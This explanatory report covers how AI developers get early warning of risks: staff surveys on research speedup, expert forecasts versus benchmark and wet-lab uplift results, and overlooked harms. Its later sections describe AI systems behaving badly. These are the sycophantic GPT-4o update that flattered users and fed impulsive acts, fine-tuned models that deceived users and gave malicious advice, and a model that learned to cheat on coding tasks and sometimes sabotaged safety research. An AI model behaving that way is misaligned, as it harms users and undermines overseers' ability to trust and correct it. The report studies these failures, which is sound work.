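Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times the one it had observed. Redwood thinks this is far too high if the number refers to how much faster people work. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost eight, which is larger than the disagreement among most of the employees. Redwood's own estimate is uncertain because it depends on the exponent, and Redwood considers values between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Staff would have to become about 21 times as fast to double progress at an exponent of 0.3, while slightly less than a fourfold gain would be enough at 0.7.

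So Anthropic could not have determined whether it had reached its threshold from employees' answers alone, even if they were perfectly accurate. The company would also need to know how much research depends on computing power, which people can't learn from using a model. Redwood still believes that carefully asking insiders is one of the best ways to measure AI's effect on research, especially for a model the public can't use. It wants Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, and preferably to let outsiders run the survey.

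### Anthropic's automation index

By September 2026, Anthropic was also using a measure that depends less on how productive people feel. It reported in a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. The February figure is consistent with the majority view in the Opus 4.6 survey that the model was not ready to take over a researcher's job.

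The R&D Automation Index measures who does the work, while the earlier surveys were mostly about how much faster or better the work goes, and one can't easily be converted into the other. If the 26% referred to working time, and Claude did its share instantly but didn't help with the rest, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). But Claude also helps with work that people lead, which would raise the figure, and people spend time supervising Claude, which would lower it. Redwood had raised this difficulty with such measures before the index appeared.

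Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This avoids the problem of employees misjudging their own speed, but a model may be biased about what counts as leading. If the same kind of model makes the ratings in the same way each month, a steep rise in the ratings is more believable than their level in any one month. Changing the rating model would make the rise less believable too.

The index has not replaced judgement. According to Webull, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it believed the speedup was still less than twofold. Anthropic had become less confident of that limit because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR's later estimate doesn't settle whether the speedup has reached twofold, because its range includes values above and below that level.

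### Company researchers and academics

People inside and outside AI companies also have different views on where the technology is going. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits.

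Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected models to become good at coding first and then gradually take on more of the research. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. A few months later, Anthropic's employees noticed a similar gap when they complained about Opus 4.6's taste.

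Company researchers attributed their view to experience. One said people inside the companies had watched the models improve for years and had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Another said company leaders encouraged staff to discuss these scenarios, while an academic who raised them might lose funding. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that many promises about AI have failed.

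The groups also differ in ways other than experience. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and companies that need investors have a reason to exaggerate. Participants also said their colleagues mostly agreed with them. Ten people who discuss a subject with one another every day do not provide ten independent opinions, whether in an internal survey or an interview study.

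Field and colleagues can't say how common each view is. They invited 182 people, found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used Claude to sort some of the answers into categories. AI now does far more research work at Anthropic than it did in 2025, so developments since the interviews have so far supported the company researchers' view of the near-term trend. It is still unclear whether that leads to explosive growth.

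Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the models best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, staff judgement will matter more, because those models won't have had the kind of public use that reassured METR about Opus 4.6.

### What close contact can and cannot reveal

Someone who works with a model for weeks learns how it fails. When most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 fell short, employees could still describe the kinds of mistakes that kept it from replacing a colleague. Such observations are specific enough for others to check, and staff can notice when a familiar failure stops happening. They may also notice an ability before anyone has written a test for it.

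Working closely with a model does little to help staff answer questions that require a comparison with something they haven't seen. A programmer who uses AI all day doesn't see how long the same work would have taken without it. An employee who uses the standard tools doesn't see what an experimental set-up would achieve, and no one can tell from their own work how fast the whole company is moving.

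Developers also have to choose whom to ask. Anthropic moved away from surveying its heaviest users, whose jobs may be unusually easy to automate, but it recognised that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. Redwood would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about the definitions than from a representative sample. For early warning, Redwood has the better argument, as long as the developer doesn't present the result as the opinion of its staff as a whole. The heaviest users are likely to encounter a new ability first, and their warnings can prompt a proper test.

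Unlike most questions about AI risk, the Opus 4.6 question had a deadline. After three months, Anthropic could check whether anyone had turned the model into a replacement for a junior researcher. But an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer, so Anthropic could not tell from the check which of them understood the model better. If staff gave percentages for each new model, and the company kept their first answers, it could gradually learn whose judgement to trust.

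## How accurate are experts' forecasts of AI abilities and harms?

Forecasting researchers keep records of experts' predictions about AI and can now compare many of them with what happened. The experts mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. But in the largest trial of how much AI helps untrained people in a biology laboratory, they badly overestimated how well those people would do. Becoming more or less worried about AI in general would not correct both errors.

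### The virology test

In the 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments, about the risk of an epidemic in 2028. The median expert saw a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths that year. The experts then estimated the risk again, assuming AI had gained various abilities. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

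SecureBio, a non-profit, developed this test. Its 322 questions cover troubleshooting virology experiments, a skill people usually learn by working in a lab. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts took parts of the test and scored 22% on average.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards based on the forecast would have introduced them at least five years late.

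The experts also judged that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting around a refusal) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### Forecasts of other test scores

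People had underestimated AI's test results before. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast global risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to what later happened.

| What AI achieved | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
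|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a 21% chance happens about one time in five, so none of the experts' figures is absurd by itself. But all four outcomes were higher than the experts expected. These misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably have made all four.

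The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

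This apparent five-year error is based on only 15 problems, as a reader commenting on the results noted. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% would have meant about two. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The experts were too cautious, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how far off they were.

In April and May 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tests by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

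The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, the long-run average since 2019. At the 4.2-month doubling time seen since late 2024, the horizon would have reached about six hours. The experts seem to have relied on the older, slower trend. They also gave only a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Starting from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027 even with a seven-month doubling time.

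People who study AI models closely can repeatedly underestimate them. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher recalls that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. A forecaster who had fully corrected for one surprise would be as likely to guess too high as too low the next time, so several surprises in the same direction suggest that each correction was too small.

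### The Active Site trial

A model that matches virologists on written questions might be able to guide a beginner through real laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

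Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict this result before anyone knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the actual result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

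| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Forecast of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. This ranking is uncertain because each group was small and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents, the order of the three groups was the same more than 75% of the time. That is fair evidence that the order is right, but it comes from a single trial.

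The ranking also depends on whether forecasts are judged on the number of successes or on the size of AI's effect. Virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but they may have been closest on the size of AI's effect. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while superforecasters expected it to double. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

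The trial is much stronger evidence against the overall forecast's success rate for people with AI than against its implied estimate of how much AI helps. If 27% of people with AI could complete the tasks, about 21 of the 77 should have done so. Only four did, which is far too few to attribute to chance. The forecast also implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely (27% ÷ 12%). The trial can't rule that out, because with only nine successes in total, the range for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

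The trial's designers also overestimated how many participants would succeed. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. However, the designers underestimated how many beginners would manage to keep human cells alive.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with some confidence that AI had no large effect on completing all three core tasks.

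### Why test scores and practical help differ

An expert has already worked out what to ask in a test, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to recognise that something is wrong, describe it, and notice when the answer is mistaken. Hindustan Times reports that beginners using AI scored 28% on the virology test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. Newer models may account for some of that gap, but it suggests that beginners fail to draw out much of a model's ability, even before any practical work begins.

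*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A developer who measured uplift only with such tasks would have expected a much clearer benefit in the laboratory than Active Site found.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which people learn by watching and practising. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

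Bad advice was another cause. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) measured how much this mattered in one of the core tasks. Participants first had to choose the right materials from a list, which took no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them finished the task, so poor laboratory technique looked like the main obstacle.

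But many of the 56 had also requested materials they didn't need and, according to their notebooks, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. Still, models can improve at giving advice much faster than beginners can gain practical experience, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

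The chance of a harm that needs several steps also depends heavily on the hardest step. Suppose a beginner has a 90% chance of completing each of two steps and an 8% chance of completing a third, so the chance of completing all three is 6.5%. An AI model that made the first two steps certain would raise that chance only to 8%, even though it would score perfectly on tests of those two steps. A later model that also raised the third step from 8% to 40% would make success five times as likely. Practical risk can therefore stay almost flat while test scores rise, and then increase sharply.

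Newer tests are designed to measure more of the judgement that real work requires. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments and did better with a one-sentence hint, so they seemed to have knowledge they failed to apply. The test has only 20 tasks, and it scores agents against what the laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best choice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests may be too tidy because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday experiments fail and give conflicting results.

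Trials have their own errors, and nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate risk overall. Active Site's participants had a stocked laboratory, which someone planning an attack would have to set up. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never showed it a picture of their work. A determined group could spend months learning to use a model well. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that such results can't be the only basis for judging risk.

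### Forecasts of harm

The laboratory trial's surprising results had little effect on respondents' estimates of the chance of an actual outbreak. Parry and colleagues had asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 respondents who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, since a trained scientist or a laboratory accident could also cause an outbreak, and the trial tested neither.

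The starting figure of 0.3% is harder to explain. In the earlier study, experts had said the risk would be about 1.5% once AI matched a top team on the virology test. By the time of the second survey, o3 had done that, but the median forecaster still gave the old baseline. The two panels contained different people, so this doesn't show that anyone abandoned their own forecast. Some forecasters may also have expected developers' new safeguards to offset the danger. Even so, developers should be careful about assuming that experts who say "the risk would be five times higher if AI could do this" will raise the alarm when it can.

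It will take a very long time to learn from events which estimate was right. The chance of ten years without such an outbreak is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

A good record on other questions doesn't help much in deciding whose forecasts of AI harms to trust, either. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about long-term catastrophic risks.

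### Subject experts and practised forecasters

Doubts about expert forecasts are older than modern AI. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s and found them about as accurate as random guessing. Tetlock later found that some people do much better, and called them superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted those 60 days away.

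Neither superforecasters nor subject experts have a clear advantage in forecasting AI. Superforecasters predicted the results of the Active Site trial more accurately than subject experts, but were less accurate on the AI tests in the 2022 tournament. Across all the tournament questions with known answers, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

One possible explanation for these results is that superforecasters usually expect less change. In the tournament, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50, so superforecasters were closer. They were also closer on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which developed more slowly than either group expected. The same caution made them less accurate on AI tests, where progress was fast. Their caution may be weakening, since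 the median superforecaster now expects an 80% horizon of eight hours on METR's tests by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030.

The virologists' large error is still surprising, because they know laboratory work better than anyone else in the survey. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. Knowing how to do a task is also different from knowing what fraction of beginners will succeed, and few virologists have had reason to count. Similarly, most staff at AI companies have never watched a beginner use a model in a laboratory. A developer could ask virologists which steps are hardest and ask experienced forecasters how many people will complete them.

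### Averaging, keeping score and recording predictions

Averaging helps when people make different mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large improvement. But it was no more accurate than a program that extended the existing trend. Individual forecasters were less accurate than both that program and one that assumed nothing would change. Averaging can't remove an error that most of the group shares, as the median forecast of 27% for the Active Site trial shows.

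The accuracy of an average forecast depends on whose forecasts go into it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting programs and professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs did almost as well as the professionals, trailing them by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 programs trailed by 12.08 points.

Checking the accuracy of forecasts can take years. When the Forecasting Research Institute assessed its 2022 tournament in 2025, only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Developers can get results sooner by asking staff to forecast things that can soon be checked, such as the next model's score on a particular test or the outcome of a trial already under way. It is also useful to compare these forecasts with simple trends, because anyone whose forecasts are repeatedly less accurate than a straight trend line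 needs a good reason to depart from it.

Recording predictions beforehand guards against hindsight bias. Without the forecasts of 12% and 27%, many people could have said after the Active Site result that it was obvious beginners would struggle. People can also record in advance how they would respond to a result. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it rose to 1.3%.

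Respondents' estimates of outbreak risk were also much closer together in the second survey, after they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This may mean they had learned something, but people can converge on a wrong answer too.

### A repeat with newer models

No team appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The forecasters had just overestimated AI, so they may have moved their predictions too close to the 2025 result. They also made their predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from wrong advice on points that newer models get right.

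The METR post recommends running such trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker tests developers use for each release. It puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, comparable to building a leading biology test, and says the need for skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial.

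This schedule is acceptable only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. Even for other models, a trial's warning may come late. Active Site's trial began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. An equally long trial that began when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would produce results in May 2027.

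## Which harms do developers tend to overlook?

Experts can forecast a harm only if somebody has thought to ask about it, so developers can miss harms that nobody has raised. They also miss harms that somebody noticed but others thought unimportant. Interviews with people who build AI products suggest that they watch most closely for faults that would make the product fail, and less closely for harm to people and things outside it.

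### The IBM interviews

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who had worked on AI agents for uses such as customer support, IT and banking. Before the interview, each developer was given eight principles, such as reliability and fairness, and chose the three that worried them most for their product. They then rated the relevance of the risks under those three. In the interview, they ranked five risks, picked at random from those they had rated relevant, and explained the order.

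| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate output | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Attacks on connected tools and data | 10 |
| Agents breaking the rules set for them | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for an agent's actions | 8 |
| Results that vary from one run to the next | 8 |

The developers ranked these risks largely by how each would affect the product. Fourteen considered how well the agent would do its task, 13 whether people would use it, 12 how badly it could fail in live use, 11 whether it would break the law, and nine whether the risk mattered to clients or current business goals. One gave a low rank to the risk of the agent exploiting users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". Some developers, however, ranked a risk higher because nobody knew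 how to fix it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to job losses and users' privacy, which were both among the public's main worries in an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries. The privacy finding needs some care because 14 developers did raise leaks, though they were mostly thinking of company records and customer data. One gave leaks priority because clients always ask about them. The developers seldom discussed how it affects users that an agent may need their personal data and a log of what they do.

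The evidence that developers overlook job losses is weaker than it looks. Job losses came under the principle of human, social and environmental wellbeing, so developers who chose three other principles never rated them. Their choice shows which principles they prioritized, but they may still have thought about jobs. Lee and colleagues make a similar point and attribute the gap to company procedures that gave developers few chances to raise such harms.

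Developers also had practical reasons not to address a risk. Twenty-two said safeguards added engineering work, and 15 described risks that came from another team's component or seemed to be someone else's job. One called himself "the tech guy" and said regulation was "not really my concern".

These results come from people at one company who had already worked on reducing risks, so other product developers may notice even less. The participants build products on top of AI models. They are not the researchers at frontier companies who train the models and test them for catastrophic abilities.

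### What frontier developers report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers, including the frontier companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had published with new models. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven social effects, and did the same for later studies, most of them by outsiders. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the researchers searched for outside studies by topic, so they mostly found ones with something to report.

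Anthropic averaged 1.33 for sensitive content, such as hate speech, but zero for environmental costs and for the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. OpenAI averaged 1.29, 0.29 and 0.24 on the same topics. Ten interviews with developers suggest why the scores differ between topics. One developer said that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another linked toxic content to reputational risk, which companies already manage. IBM's developers ranked their risks in a similar way.

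A developer can score low on a harm that its staff have noticed. Developers reported environmental impacts in much more detail before late 2023, so at least some of them know how to measure them. One interviewee said companies now leave them out to avoid looking bad, and another said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. A test designed to find unknown harms won't help when a company already knows about a harm and prefers not to discuss it.

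### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update before releasing it. The updated model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. Safety tests focused on malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. A small number of ordinary users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

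None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. It therefore had to weigh favorable test results against a few testers' unease. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault because OpenAI judged it by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had partly trained the update on. People often like being agreed with, so a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. The trial therefore provided much less independent evidence that the update was good than it appeared to.

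Accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if the team discussed this outside the formal test. If the newspaper is right, the testers' warning was much more specific than OpenAI suggests. In both accounts, the people deciding on the release knew of the testers' doubts, so the main failure was in how they weighed them.

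By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also said behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the measurements look good. This last change matters most for early warning, because a sycophancy test can detect only sycophancy. The change will also delay some harmless updates. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

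### Users in distress

OpenAI's leaders had received signs of a more serious problem a month before the update. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), in March 2025 they got a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and concluded that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening" (quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*).

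OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of the scale of such conversations. By then ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Sign, in a given week | Share of users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
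|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together.

These shares are too small to show up in an ordinary trial. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and an average satisfaction score would not show what happened to them. A user who is losing touch with reality may even look like a success, because they return every day and give good ratings.

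The estimates are uncertain because a detector for a rare condition produces many false positives. Suppose that 300 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 240 of them but wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users would report about 740 per million, or 0.074%, which is more than twice the true share. (These error rates are invented; OpenAI did not publish its detector's.) A detector can also miss people who never mention their symptoms. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

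More importantly, the figures count people who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. In any group of 800 million people, some will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would also need to know how often ChatGPT makes their condition worse. If it did so for 1% of the 560,000, that would be 5,600 people in one week.

OpenAI estimated that its October update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. In an automated test on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, 92% of the new model's replies met the company's standard, compared with 27% for the version released in August. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies. They agreed with one another about what counts as a good reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

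Automated systems can misjudge severity too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes conversations in which ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because the program that classifies messages rated them as less serious than they were.

People still disagree about whether chatbots cause psychosis, worsen it, or are simply used by people who were already becoming ill. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a software developer in Toronto who spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after ChatGPT persuaded him that he was living in a simulation. It notes that "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis and that the evidence is anecdotal. The experts cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* say chatbots can reinforce harmful thoughts, particularly in people with a history of mental health problems.

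Individual cases can't show whether a chatbot caused someone's psychosis, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same person without it. Comparing similar users who had different versions of the model would provide better evidence. If flattering versions make people ill, signs of psychosis should be more common among their users some weeks later. Only OpenAI has the data for this comparison. It has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which is sensible even if the model only occasionally worsens an existing illness.

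### A result that experts did not expect

OpenAI's staff had discussed flattery, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found a fault that almost nobody seems to have considered. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

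In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model then gave malicious advice, deceived users and sometimes praised the Nazis. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The model could answer the same question well on one attempt and badly on the next.

Owain Evans, a co-author of the paper, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the misalignment disappeared when the researchers used the same examples with secure code. It also mostly disappeared when users in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class on computer security. So the misalignment depended on both the flaws in the code and the assistant's deception. It may have spread beyond code because a model can more easily learn to be a bad assistant in general than one that is malicious only about code. *Emergent Misalignment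 Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports this explanation, reporting that the general solution is more stable and efficient.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers how surprising they would find various results, without saying which ones had occurred. This guards against hindsight bias. The respondents did not expect what had happened. Evans calls it "a little survey", so it is weak evidence of how many experts would have been surprised. But the respondents had an easier task than a developer's staff, because they were told the right experiment. Staff would first have to think of testing a model's political views after training it to write code.

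Later work helps explain the result. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the original model's internal activity as it processed the harmful training examples and 822 test questions. They then trained the model on those examples and had another AI system rate its answers for "evilness". The closer a question's activity had been to that of the training examples, the more evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness (−1 would be a perfect inverse correlation). When they rewrote the same harmful content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, misaligned answers fell by about half.

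This could help developers decide which questions to test after training. However, Li and colleagues already knew that narrow training could cause broad misalignment, so their success doesn't show that anyone would have predicted it in 2024. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect fragile, as small features of the training data, including reply length, strongly influenced whether the model appeared to recover.

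The fault also appears outside artificial experiments. According to Evans, Anthropic trained a model in a set-up close to its normal one, but included some coding tasks on which the model could cheat. The model learned to cheat, became more broadly misaligned and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. Evans adds that Anthropic staff use "helpful-only" models internally to measure dangerous abilities, because these models don't refuse requests. The models turned out to have some unintended misalignment, which the staff using them had not known about.

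### Ways to find untested harms

Developers have several ways to look for harms they don't already test for. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from individual cases, and no controlled trial appears to have compared them.

In open-ended testing, testers explore a model without a fixed set of questions, either as ordinary users or as attackers. Before the GPT-4o release, this was the only check that produced a warning, but managers found it easy to overrule because it was only an impression. Staff could have measured the problem, probably within a day, by giving the old and new models the same hundred bad ideas and counting how often each model approved. Lee and colleagues suggest using AI to list possible harms during product design and to attack the product automatically, but they did not test either idea.

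User feedback helped to reveal the flattery within two days of the full release. The emails of March 2025 came a month earlier, but a company that read only negative feedback would have missed them because the senders were delighted with ChatGPT. Ratings were misleading in this case because they favoured the harmful behaviour. Written comments can tell staff more, but they arrive only after people have begun using the model.

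Reuel and colleagues warn that tests designed without affected people may reflect only the researchers' assumptions. For example, a bias test that recognises just two genders can't detect harm to non-binary people. One developer they interviewed wanted better ways for people without technical training to describe their experiences. Specialists may also be consulted late. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update by writing good replies, rating the model's answers and giving advice. Their ratings are fair evidence that the new model was better, but OpenAI had already identified the problem before asking for their help.

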